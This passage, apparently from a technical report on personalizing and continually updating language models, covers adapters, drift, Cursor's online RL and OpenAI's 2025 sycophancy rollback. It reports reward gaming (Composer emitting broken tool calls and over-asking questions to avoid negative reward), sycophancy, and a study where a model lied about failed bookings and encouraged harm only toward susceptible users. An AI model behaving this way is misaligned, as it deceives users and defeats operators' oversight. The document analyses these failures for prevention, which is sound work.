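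Smaller adapters reduce the storage needed. WASP's user state takes 8.7 megabytes per person, or 8.7 terabytes for a million people. It may be possible to reduce this much further, because private adapters have a lot in common.

In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) trained separate OPPU adapters for many users and looked for overlap. They took 32 directions, out of roughly 4,000 possible, from one group's adapters and found that between 54% and 68% of other users' adapters lay along them, compared with 0.8% for random directions. Some of that overlap comes from the task itself. Directions built from randomly assembled groups of data instead of real users also captured a substantial share, but 14 to 21 percentage points less.

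They also found that a single fixed adapter for each person has a problem, because one person's needs vary from request to request. Someone who wants brevity in emails may want detail in code reviews. They measured how much each request would gain from strengthening each of eight shared directions. These gains were more similar among one user's requests than between different users, which suggests a personal pattern. But differences between requests from the same user still accounted for 83% of the variation on movie tags and 61% on news categories.

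The LINEUP system keeps a shared bank of 32 small adapter components. It uses the user's history to narrow the choice of components and the current request to determine how to combine four of them. For each user, it trains only a code of eight numbers, which adjusts the model's internal values through shared matrices. Each OPPU adapter in the comparison had 4.19 million numbers.

LINEUP did better than private adapters on all six tasks. It tagged 64.5% of movies correctly, compared with 61.9% for private adapters, and its ROUGE-1 for paper titles was 56.4, compared with 53.5. For 1,024 users, the stored parameters took up 151 megabytes instead of 8.6 gigabytes, and each further user adds 16 bytes. Those bytes hold only the trained code, and the system also has to keep the history, or scores calculated from it, to choose the components.

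Very little of the improvement came from the code fitted to each user. On movie tags, the model scored 47.0% without personalization, 63.4% with the shared components alone and 64.5% with the fitted code added. The user's history still mattered because it selected the components, and accuracy fell to 49.7% when the system picked the candidate components at random. These results suggest that if the system stored a complete adapter for every user, the adapters would mostly duplicate one another.

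The comparison leaves out a strong competitor, a private adapter combined with retrieved text. Tan and colleagues had tested that combination on the same benchmark and base model. It scored 64.5% on movie tags and 83.8% on news categories, compared with 64.5% and 82.2% for LINEUP, which did better on headlines, titles and tweets. Although results from separate studies are only roughly comparable, private adapters with retrieval are clearly still competitive on quality, but they take more storage.

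Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, use an even simpler structure. Standard LoRA changes a weight matrix by the product BA. They share B and A among all users and place a short personal vector z between them:

ΔW = B diag(z) A

Each number in z adjusts the strength of one shared direction. A separate network computes z from a few examples, so adding a new user requires no training. The method did particularly well with a single example, when there is almost no data to train a full adapter.

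Sharing components changes who a mistake can affect. While the shared part stays frozen, one user's code can't influence another's answers. If the operator retrains the shared part, everybody's personalization may change at once, and the stored codes may no longer have the same effect.

Operators can also check whether their adapters are personal by swapping them between users. Xie and colleagues tested WASP with the user's own history, a stranger's history or no history. Its output with the user's own history was at least as good as with both alternatives in 58% of cases, compared with 44% for an earlier hypernetwork. The earlier hypernetwork's adapters for different users were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means that they point in exactly the same direction). Storing such an adapter for each user would take more space than storing one shared adapter, with almost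 no gain in personalization.

### Updates that make the adapter worse

An adapter that trains repeatedly on one person's data can lose abilities the person still needs. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained a single adapter on three tasks in turn, with 500 examples each: classifying statements by central banks, answering school science questions and doing arithmetic. They used three models of about a billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, and tested all three tasks after each stage. The starting values below are calculated from the changes they report.

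| Model | Average on all tasks, start → end | Arithmetic, start → end | Drift at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 40.4% → 32.0% | 37.1% → 13.6% | 8.0 |
| Llama | 42.5% → 48.5% | 50.6% → 24.3% | 3.8 |
| Qwen | 38.0% → 59.1% | 37.1% → 37.9% | 3.3 |

Gemma ended up worse overall than it would have been without personalization. Its accuracy on the bank statements fell by 24 points as soon as it trained on science. Llama's average rose even though its arithmetic got twice as bad, so tracking only the average would have missed the decline. Training on arithmetic made all three models worse at arithmetic than they had been just before. Paula and colleagues had reduced every training answer to a bare letter or number, so the models may have learned to answer without working through the problem. A user who likes short answers could train an adapter to do the same.

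The drift column shows how far each model's predictions moved from its base model's on a fixed set of prompts it never trained on, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the first token of the answer. Across 18 checkpoints from two task orders, more drift went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68). But the correlation was −0.85 when arithmetic came last and only −0.29, which could easily be chance, when it came first. Qwen and Llama drifted by similar amounts but had very different results. Measuring only the first token probably makes drift a less reliable sign of lost accuracy, because a model that starts its answer with "7" instead of "Let's" has a high divergence whether or not 7 is right. The measure takes little enough compute to use as a warning, but somebody then has to test what changed.

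These were benchmark tasks, and a real person's requests would seldom change so abruptly. But the underlying problem extends beyond this experiment. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) describes training on a narrow set of texts, without mixing in general material, as an established cause of lost general ability, including the ability to follow instructions. Larger models aren't reliably less prone to this loss. Low-rank adapters disturb existing behavior less than full training, but they learn less.

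As precautions, the operator can mix general examples into each update and stop training early. In *Aplaud* (2026), increasing the number of passes over each user's data from five to ten lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 76.9% on one dataset and from 65.4% to 64.3% on another, because the model had started to memorize the few examples it had.

### Keeping experience in weights or as text

Instead of keeping an adapter, a system can store the user's or workplace's history as text and put it back in the context window. A history of 20,000 tokens takes up roughly 80 kilobytes, about a thousandth of the size of the adapter described above, and the user can read and correct it. However, the model has to process the text again for each request.

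The two most direct comparisons of stored text and weight updates had opposite results. Mirtaheri and colleagues got 49.4% success with stored text and 37.0% with weight updates, while Fallah and colleagues got 24.1% with stored text and 75.2% with weight updates.

Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a nine-billion-parameter model a series of 21 to 44 related tasks in each environment, in five different orders. The model made 16 parallel attempts at each task, and the researchers scored the attempts before the model could learn from them. The model then kept the best attempts in its context, up to about 76,000 tokens, trained a LoRA adapter on them, or did both. The weight updates used reinforcement learning, which makes the steps of above-average attempts more likely.

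| Environment | No adaptation | Weights | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| File-management apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |

Keeping earlier attempts as text worked far better than storing them in weights in three environments, and about equally well in the fourth. Judging by the agents' logs, this was probably because an agent that could read its earlier attempts no longer had to look up how the apps worked or explore the laboratory, so it finished sooner.

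In the database tasks, agents with stored text also increasingly submitted a fix without running a single query to check it. Reinforcement learning brought the checks back because attempts that skipped them received lower rewards. Adding it to the best text policy raised the overall score by only 2.2 points, not much more than the uncertainty in the averages. Adding it to a policy that also stored failed attempts raised the score by 6.3 points and helped in all 20 combinations of environment and task order.

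An adapter trained alongside stored text may come to depend on it. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested the adapter and the text separately in some of the finished agents, using tasks the agents had already seen. In the code repository, one agent solved 43.8% of tasks with both, 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the text. In the file-management apps, the adapter without its text did worse than the original model. An operator who deletes the text to save money should therefore retest the adapter on its own.

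Fallah and colleagues tested an eight-billion-parameter model that had to obey several rules at once, such as keeping a password secret and always answering in formal English, while another model tried to make it break one. The attacker had three tries per scenario and adjusted its approach after each failure. After each of the 100 scenarios, the defending model either added a record to its context or trained its adapter by *self-distillation*. In this method, a slowly changing copy of the model receives feedback on the answer, and the adapter learns to match that copy's predictions without receiving the feedback.

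The headline figure slightly overstates the advantage of weight updates, because the final test included scenarios that the model had trained on. On scenarios it hadn't reached yet, the model still succeeded 61.2% of the time with weight updates, compared with 28.3% with text. It also lost less of its earlier skill with weight updates, 4.2 points compared with 8.9.

The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

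- **What there was to learn.** How an app works is a fact that the agent can look up in its notes. Obeying every rule under pressure is closer to a habit. Fallah and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one weakness, while the defender has to satisfy rules in combinations that its old examples may not cover.
- **What the text contained.** Mirtaheri and colleagues stored whole attempts, often successful ones that the agent could imitate. Fallah and colleagues stored the attacker's messages with a verdict and some feedback, in 20,000 tokens, and left out the model's own replies. A context full of attacks and no good answers might not teach much.
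- **What the updates learned from.** Self-distillation was the best method in one study and did slightly worse than nothing in the other. Fallah and colleagues' feedback told the model outright that its instructions took priority over the user, which is most of what it needed to know.
- **How often they reused the data.** Fallah and colleagues kept each exchange for up to 50 updates. With a limit of one, self-distillation reached only 45.3%. Mirtaheri and colleagues took three self-distillation steps per task.

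Neither study varied these one at a time, so we can't say which matters most. The difference between facts and habits seems the most likely explanation. It fits the results on personal writing reasonably well, where retrieval helps with specifics and an adapter helps when no past example matches. A useful next experiment would be to rerun the rule-following task with complete, successful answers in a larger context.

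The designs also have different requirements for use in a real service. Reinforcement learning in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study used 32 attempts at every task and an automatic grader. That is feasible for a code repository with a test suite, but most personal requests, such as writing an email, are not repeated 32 times and have no automatic grader. Fallah and colleagues needed only one pass through each scenario, but they still used a program to judge every answer.

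### What isolation protects and what it hides

If the base weights stay frozen and every request loads the right adapter, nothing one user does can change another user's answers. A person who spends months teaching an assistant to be rude makes only their own assistant rude. The operator can also delete an adapter without retraining anything, which helps with requests to erase personal data. One user's activity could affect another's answers if the operator merged private adapters into a shared model or used a shared replay store, or if a bug loaded the wrong adapter.

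The drawback is that nobody else notices harmful changes either. Take the earlier example, in which each update moves some behavior by a random amount of about 0.1, and suppose there is no overall trend. After 10,000 updates, a typical adapter has moved by about 10 in one direction or the other, but the average over a million adapters has moved by only about 0.01. An operator who watches only the average would conclude that the system is stable, even though about a third of the users have adapters that have moved by more than 10.

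Rare failures are hard to see in a service's average accuracy. If one adapter in a thousand drops from 80% accuracy to 40%, the average falls by only 0.04 percentage points, but a thousand out of every million users have a broken assistant. They may not complain, because they have no other version to compare it with. Users may even be pleased if their adapter has gradually learned to agree with everything they say.

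The operator therefore has to compare each adapter with the base model and look at the worst cases as well as the average. Running 200 test prompts on a million adapters produces 200 million answers, so a measure of drift that takes little compute could help choose which adapters to test fully. Paula and colleagues suggest automatically restoring an earlier version when the divergence gets too high, but they caution that nobody has established where to set the limit.

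A workplace adapter makes some of this easier. If a million users belong to teams of 50, there are 20,000 adapters, which need 1.7 terabytes instead of 84. Each has more data to learn from, and colleagues can notice when the assistant starts to behave strangely. But one employee's bad habits now affect 49 other people, and the adapter can reveal that employee's secrets to them. A search tool can check whether the reader has permission to open a document before it puts the text in the prompt. An adapter has no such check, because everyone on the team uses the same weights. If a manager's drafts about planned layoffs go into the training data, the model may reveal something about the layoffs to the employees affected. It is safer to train the team's adapter only on material that every member may read, and to keep the rest in private adapters or as text with access controls.

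## Pooling updates across users

An operator can also combine what it learns from many users into one shared set of weights. A correction from one customer may improve another customer's answers, but a harmful update reaches everybody. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and OpenAI have both described in some detail how they did this. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT in April 2025 after training it partly on users' ratings.

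### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor started with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, so each suggestion gets a clear verdict. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

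0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by showing nothing when p is below 25%. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Users mostly gained by being interrupted less.

Cursor then applied the method to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands on a user's instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a repeating cycle:

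1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, to users.
2. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behavior more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
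5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one and the cycle starts again.

The process takes about five hours. Speed matters because this kind of training works best on the behavior of the model being updated. Feedback on an older version is less useful and makes it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps. Even fresh feedback is noisy, so each step needs a large batch. Cursor accepts these difficulties and trains on feedback from real users because it can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well but can't simulate the programmer as well.

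Composer's weights change between requests, when a new checkpoint replaces the old one, whereas a test-time training layer's weights change while it processes input. Although one could reasonably call Composer's updates very frequent retraining, they raise the same policy questions as test-time training. What one person does in the morning can change the answers others get in the afternoon, so the operator has to decide how long that influence lasts, whom it reaches and which interactions count. All of Composer's weights are adapted state in this sense, so the only way to reset them is to restore an older checkpoint.

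Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

All three are modest improvements, but Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting values or the margins of error. Faster responses might also explain some of the drop in complaints. An edit can stay in the code simply because nobody has noticed its faults yet. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so a fault that appears a month later wouldn't affect the reward for the edit that caused it.

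### Two behaviors that the reward encouraged by mistake

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to produce broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward.

This could happen without anything like a plan. If the model nearly always fails at some task, its valid attempts get negative rewards, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities of all its possible actions add up to 1, so the actions that training ignores, which included broken calls, become more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem.

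The other mistake was harder to fix because it involved asking the user clarifying questions, which is the right response to an ambiguous request. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. The reward function never gave it a reason to stop asking and write the code. Cursor caught this by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate, which would otherwise have dropped steeply.

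Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works as intended because a programmer who is typing hasn't asked for a suggestion, but someone who gives Composer a task has asked for an edit. An operator who reuses a reward in a new product should therefore check what reward the model gets for avoiding the task.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live use makes such failures more likely but also harder to hide, since real users complain when the tool doesn't do its job. They see each failure as a bug report on the training system. This is convincing when users can see the failure, but much less so when they can't or are happy with it. A programmer, for example, soon notices an assistant that only asks questions.

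### Does the cycle continue under the new owner?

It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle still runs. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product was renamed Grok Build at the end of November (Bonifacic, 2026).

The company can apparently still collect the data. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, captured Cursor's data policy on September 9, after the sale. By the site's interpretation, the policy lets Cursor train on prompts, code and editor actions when a customer has turned Privacy Mode off. That permission doesn't show how often the company trains on the data, or whether it updates a live model with it.

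User feedback can also reach the weights more slowly, through the training of the next model. In a talk reported in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Lee Robinson, who works on model behavior at Cursor, said the company classifies the weaknesses that users report through ratings and comments, and runs A/B tests to see which checkpoint they prefer. Cursor then turns the findings into evaluations and harder training problems for the next model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes further training on curated data, then training on example solutions, then reinforcement learning for Grok 4.6, which Cursor presented as an early product of its work with SpaceX. Either process could run alongside live updates, so neither account shows whether the weights also change during use. A customer who needs to know can ask how often the weights change and whether an old version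 remains available.

### The arithmetic of averaging

In the earlier invented example, each update moved a model's readiness to agree with mistaken claims by 0.01 on average, with a random spread of 0.1. Suppose 10,000 users each contribute an update of this kind and the operator applies the average. If the random parts are independent, the spread of the average is 0.1 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.001, which is a hundred times smaller than for a single update. The average effect is still 0.01, because every user's update has the same bias.

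As before, the expected shift after n updates is 0.01 × n. With N users, the spread is

0.1 × √n / √N.

| Updates | Expected shift | Spread for one private adapter | Spread for a model pooled over 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |

Almost no pooled updates move the score against the trend, whereas almost half of one user's updates do. This helps an operator who measures the score, because a bias that was invisible in any single private update is now ten times the noise. If nobody measures the score, pooling offers no protection. At one update every five hours, the shared model would receive about 1,750 updates in a year and shift by about 17.5, if nothing saturated.

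Averaging removes less noise when users' reactions are related, as when an outage annoys everybody on the same afternoon. If ρ is the correlation between any two users' random parts, the spread of one pooled update is

0.1 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

If the noise in different users' updates has a pairwise correlation of only 0.01, averaging updates from 10,000 users reduces its standard deviation about tenfold, rather than the hundredfold expected if the noise were independent. Adding another million users would hardly reduce the correlated noise further.

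Tests that compare each checkpoint only with the one before can also miss a steady bias. If accuracy drops by a hundredth of a percentage point at each checkpoint, no ordinary test will detect any single drop, but the losses add up to 17.5 points over the year. The operator should also compare each new checkpoint with a fixed older one.

Treating the model as one number hides the influence a single user can have. When updates from 10,000 people are averaged, each person supplies only a ten-thousandth of the average, but a network can learn a specific response to a specific kind of question. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's feedback can lastingly change a shared model's behavior.

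### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

OpenAI's sycophancy update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is a real example of a bias that many users seem to have shared. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each after new training, rather than updating it on a five-hour cycle. That training scores the model's answers with several reward signals, which may cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested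 alone.

OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI gave no measurements that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The update is therefore strong evidence that a harmful change in a shared model can pass a large company's checks, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings caused that change.

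Before launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but their main concern was tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results rather than the testers' impressions. No launch test measured sycophancy, and an A/B test was especially unlikely to catch it, because a model trained to please users will tend to do well on a test that measures whether users are pleased.

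The company took about four days from the start of the rollout to the start of the rollback:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Started the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed it |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the behavior was unacceptable, and changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm |
| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

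Changing the instructions was faster than changing the weights, so operators of shared models should have both remedies ready. The rollback was fairly simple because there was one recent update to undo. At Cursor's pace, nine more checkpoints could have followed in the two days between the end of the rollout and the decision to act. Each would have been trained partly on users' reactions to the one before. An operator in that position has to identify the last good checkpoint and keep the feedback collected since then out of the next round of training.

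In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter first account, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B results are good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let some volunteers try certain models before release.

### Users who can be manipulated into approving

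If a shared model flatters everyone, somebody will probably complain, but it could also learn to behave badly only toward the people who reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that at first behaved acceptably in nearly all the tests. In each round, the model held conversations, other language models rated its answers as a user might, and training reinforced its behavior in the best-rated conversations and discouraged its behavior in the worst-rated ones.

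When every simulated user gave ratings that the model could game, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval for it.

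Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, while the rest rated harmful answers poorly. Background notes in the prompt described the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and behaved properly with everyone else. It did so even when the notes didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible, as long as something in the prompt distinguished the two groups.

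The averages in the previous example can't represent this, because they track a single score for the whole model. Suppose training raises a harmful tendency by 0.5 for 2% of users and leaves it unchanged for the other 98%. The average rises by 0.01, the same as if the tendency had risen by 0.01 for everyone. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the difference either, since the trained model scored about the same as the original when 2% of users were susceptible.

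The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to stop the harmful behavior, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the public tests, so an operator who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was under control. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped more. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying about successful bookings but steered users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

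The main weakness of the study is that Williams and colleagues designed the ratings, including those that rewarded harm. The study shows that a model trained this way will learn to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are or how strongly real ones would reward this behavior. The effect also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't specific to one model. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and others from the same year, in which training on feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. That study used evaluators and less serious situations, so it supports the general mechanism more than the finding about minorities of users.

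Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with a separate adapter for each user, because training could then adjust to each person's weaknesses directly. The advantage of a shared model is that the operator can search all the conversations for groups of people the model treats differently. To find a group that makes up only 2% of users, the operator has to break results down by user and examine suspicious conversations from actual use, because a general test may never include the details that trigger the behavior.

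### Learning from what users write

A thumbs-up gives little information about what a user wants, but users often explain what was wrong with a response in their next message, for instance by asking for more detail. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) analyzed WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, and found that 26.5% of user messages were retries of a request with some feedback added, rising to 83% after the fifth turn.

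Their method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), turns such messages into training pairs. The model rewrites its unsatisfactory answer in light of the user's follow-up, and training treats the rewrite as better than the original. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(β [log(π(new)/π₀(new)) − log(π(old)/π₀(old))]),

where π is the probability that the current model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is the logistic function and β controls how strongly the comparison counts. Before training, the two models agree, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, then with β at 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

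Jin and colleagues used this to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. A judging model compared its answers with ChatGPT's original ones and chose Llama's 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% afterward. Much of that gain didn't require user feedback. When the model rewrote its answers without the follow-up messages and trained on the results, it reached 46.3%. The feedback added the remaining 5.7 points. People also preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time, but only ten people took part.

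Jin and colleagues trained one model on a few interactions from each of 1,268 users and another on the same amount of data from just ten, and the model trained on more users did better. When they left out the step that removes low-quality pairs, the improvement on the user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. Pooling can therefore bring in a useful variety of requests, but most of the benefit disappears if the operator trains on unfiltered user data. The filter used a reward model, so any errors in that model's scores would also affect the result.

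This design personalizes answers without private weights. The system summarizes each user's past conversations in a short text, which it includes with the request, and the shared model learns to use these summaries. Adding the summary during use raised the preference rate from 52.0% to 54.9%, though it made the model slightly worse at following instructions. Personal information stays in the summaries, which the operator can read or delete, while updates to the shared weights draw on data from all users.

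The experiments used a fixed collection of conversations. Jin and colleagues expect larger gains from a model that keeps learning from conversations about its own answers, but they didn't test this. Such a system could also develop the feedback loops that harmed the models of Williams and colleagues.

### Federated averaging

Cursor and OpenAI process users' data on their own servers. *Federated averaging*, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google described in a 2017 paper, pools updates while leaving the raw data on users' devices. Google has used federated learning to improve word suggestions in its phone keyboard. One round works as follows:

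1. The server sends the current shared weights to a group of devices.
2. Each device trains the weights for a few steps on its own data.
3. Each device sends back its new weights, or the difference from the old ones, but not the data.
4. The server averages the results and sends the new shared weights out in the next round.

The average normally gives more influence to devices with more data. If n(k) is the number of examples on device k and n is the total, the new shared weights are

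W = Σ (n(k)/n) W(k).

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50. A device with 100 examples moves it to 0.60, and one with 300 examples moves it to 0.52. Averaging these values in proportion to the number of examples gives a new shared value of 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.52 = 0.54. Heavy users therefore have more influence, unless the operator limits how much each device can contribute.

Sending all the weights of a large language model would be impractical, since eight billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Devices could instead train and send a shared adapter. At 84 megabytes each, the size calculated earlier, 10,000 uploads would total 840 gigabytes per round. Training also has to fit on the device. If devices with very different data train for too long between averages, they may change the weights in conflicting directions.

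An update can reveal a user's data even if the data stays on the device. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from gradients, so operators often combine the method with cryptography that reveals only the sum of many updates, or with random noise that limits what anyone can infer about one person. But if the server can see only the sum, it can't inspect or reject one person's harmful update. Because the conversations stay on the device, the server also can't filter them, and filtering produced most of the gain in Jin and colleagues' experiment. Each device could do some of the filtering, but the operator would have less evidence about what the filter missed.

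Federated averaging keeps the data on users' devices instead of a central server, but the arithmetic is the same, so if users on every device reward flattery, the average model will learn to flatter.

### What speaks for pooling

The clearest advantage of pooling is that it provides more data, which matters most for rare problems. Suppose a mistake occurs once in 100,000 requests. A person who sends 20 requests a day would encounter it about once in 14 years, so a private adapter has almost no chance to learn from it. On a service with Tab's traffic, it would occur 4,000 times a day. Pooling also helps new users, who benefit from what the model has learned from others before they have any history.

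One shared model is much easier to test than a million private adapters, which no group of testers could try one by one. The operator can pay people to examine the shared model closely. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong, although the company overruled them.

A single version also makes problems easier to reproduce. If two customers report the same strange answer, engineers can load the checkpoint that produced it, find other cases and fix them all at once. This works only if the operator keeps old checkpoints and records which one produced each answer. With a new version every five hours, a two-week outside evaluation would end about 67 checkpoints after it began. A slower schedule would give evaluators time to finish before users move to another version, though Cursor's training would then rely on older feedback.

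One default may still suit many people badly, as OpenAI said of the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week at the time of the sycophancy update. Cursor has considered an intermediate policy, with versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations or kinds of work. Each version would learn from fewer people, and a bad update would reach fewer users. However, the operator would have more versions to test, and a bias that everyone in an organization shares would remain in full.

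## Moving what was learned in a session into lasting weights

A model can change over time even if the service erases all its adapted state after every session. The transcript usually survives the reset, and a summary or a saved adapter may too. If the operator later trains on any of these, part of what the model learned in the session returns in weights that the session reset doesn't affect, a process called *consolidation*.

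In the earlier invented example, resetting every 100 updates kept a model's readiness to agree with mistaken claims from rising much above 1. Suppose each day is one such cycle, and training each night carries 5% of the day's shift into the starting weights:

start(next day) = start(today) + 0.05 × (today's shift)

The score still drops back every evening, but to a point 0.05 higher than the day before, so after 200 days the starting point has risen by 10. An engineer who checks that each reset restores the starting values would find nothing wrong, because the starting values have moved.

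Removing suspicious passages from the session logs may not keep unwanted habits out of the lasting weights. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats an experiment in which a model instructed to love owls writes unrelated text such as number sequences. A filter removes anything that refers to owls, and a fresh copy of the same base model trains on the rest. The copy comes to prefer owls too, although *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that this doesn't happen when the two models have different origins. A reset model shares its origin with the adapted version that wrote the transcripts it trains on. The owl preference came from an instruction, so it is only a guess that a habit acquired through session updates would spread in the same way. Training only on what users wrote would avoid this risk.

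### Context distillation

*Context distillation* trains a model to act without a text as it did with it. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use this procedure:

1. Choose the text to absorb, such as a list of lessons from finished sessions.
2. Give the model (the student) a question without the text, and let it write an answer.
3. Show the text, the question and that answer to a frozen copy (the teacher), and record the probabilities it gives to each possible next token.
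4. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. Repeat with many questions, then stop supplying the text.

The loss at each token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)),

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's. Suppose the text says that a user wants metric units. Without it, the student gives "km" a probability of 0.3 and "miles" 0.7, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is 1.03. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.04.

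In an older version, the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to reproduce them. Ye and colleagues compared the two:

| Task | No text | Text in context | Older distillation | Student's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 75.0% | 77.6% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| Frozen Lake, a grid game | 6.3% | 20.2% | 22.9% | 26.5% |
| Medical questions (Llama, 3 billion parameters) | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |

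Both kinds of distillation outperformed the text they were meant to replace, probably in part because the student model trained on thousands of questions in the process. The operator chooses which text the model absorbs, and testing that text first can improve the result. The lessons in the first two rows were selected at random. When Ye and colleagues instead tested the candidates on separate problems and kept the best, the distilled model's score rose from 26.5% to 38.3% on Frozen Lake and from 79.7% to 80.9% on math.

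Training on the student's own answers can make corrections hard to learn, because the teacher can only react to what the student writes. The student has to produce the start of a new answer by chance before it can learn the rest. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, tried this training on math problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. It barely helped, while the older method helped substantially. In a test with invented facts, the model learned 4-token answers first and 32-token answers last. Hao and colleagues instead find the passage where an answer goes wrong, have the teacher rewrite only that passage, and train on the rewrite.

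### Online experiential learning

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, turned context distillation into a loop:

1. Users run the current model, and the service collects records of what it did and what happened next.
2. The model reads the records one at a time and adds general lessons to a growing list.
3. The operator distills the lessons into the weights, using situations from a second set of records.
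4. The new model goes back to users, and the loop starts again.

They tested it on two grid games whose rules the model had to discover. In Sokoban, one of the two, the untrained model won 7.5% of games. Distilling the raw records raised this to only 7.8%, while distilling the extracted lessons raised it to 21.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from extracting the lessons, a step that also drops the details of each session. The lessons also worked better when they suited the model. On Frozen Lake, a small model reached 31.1% with lessons from its own games and 22.7% with lessons from a larger model's games.

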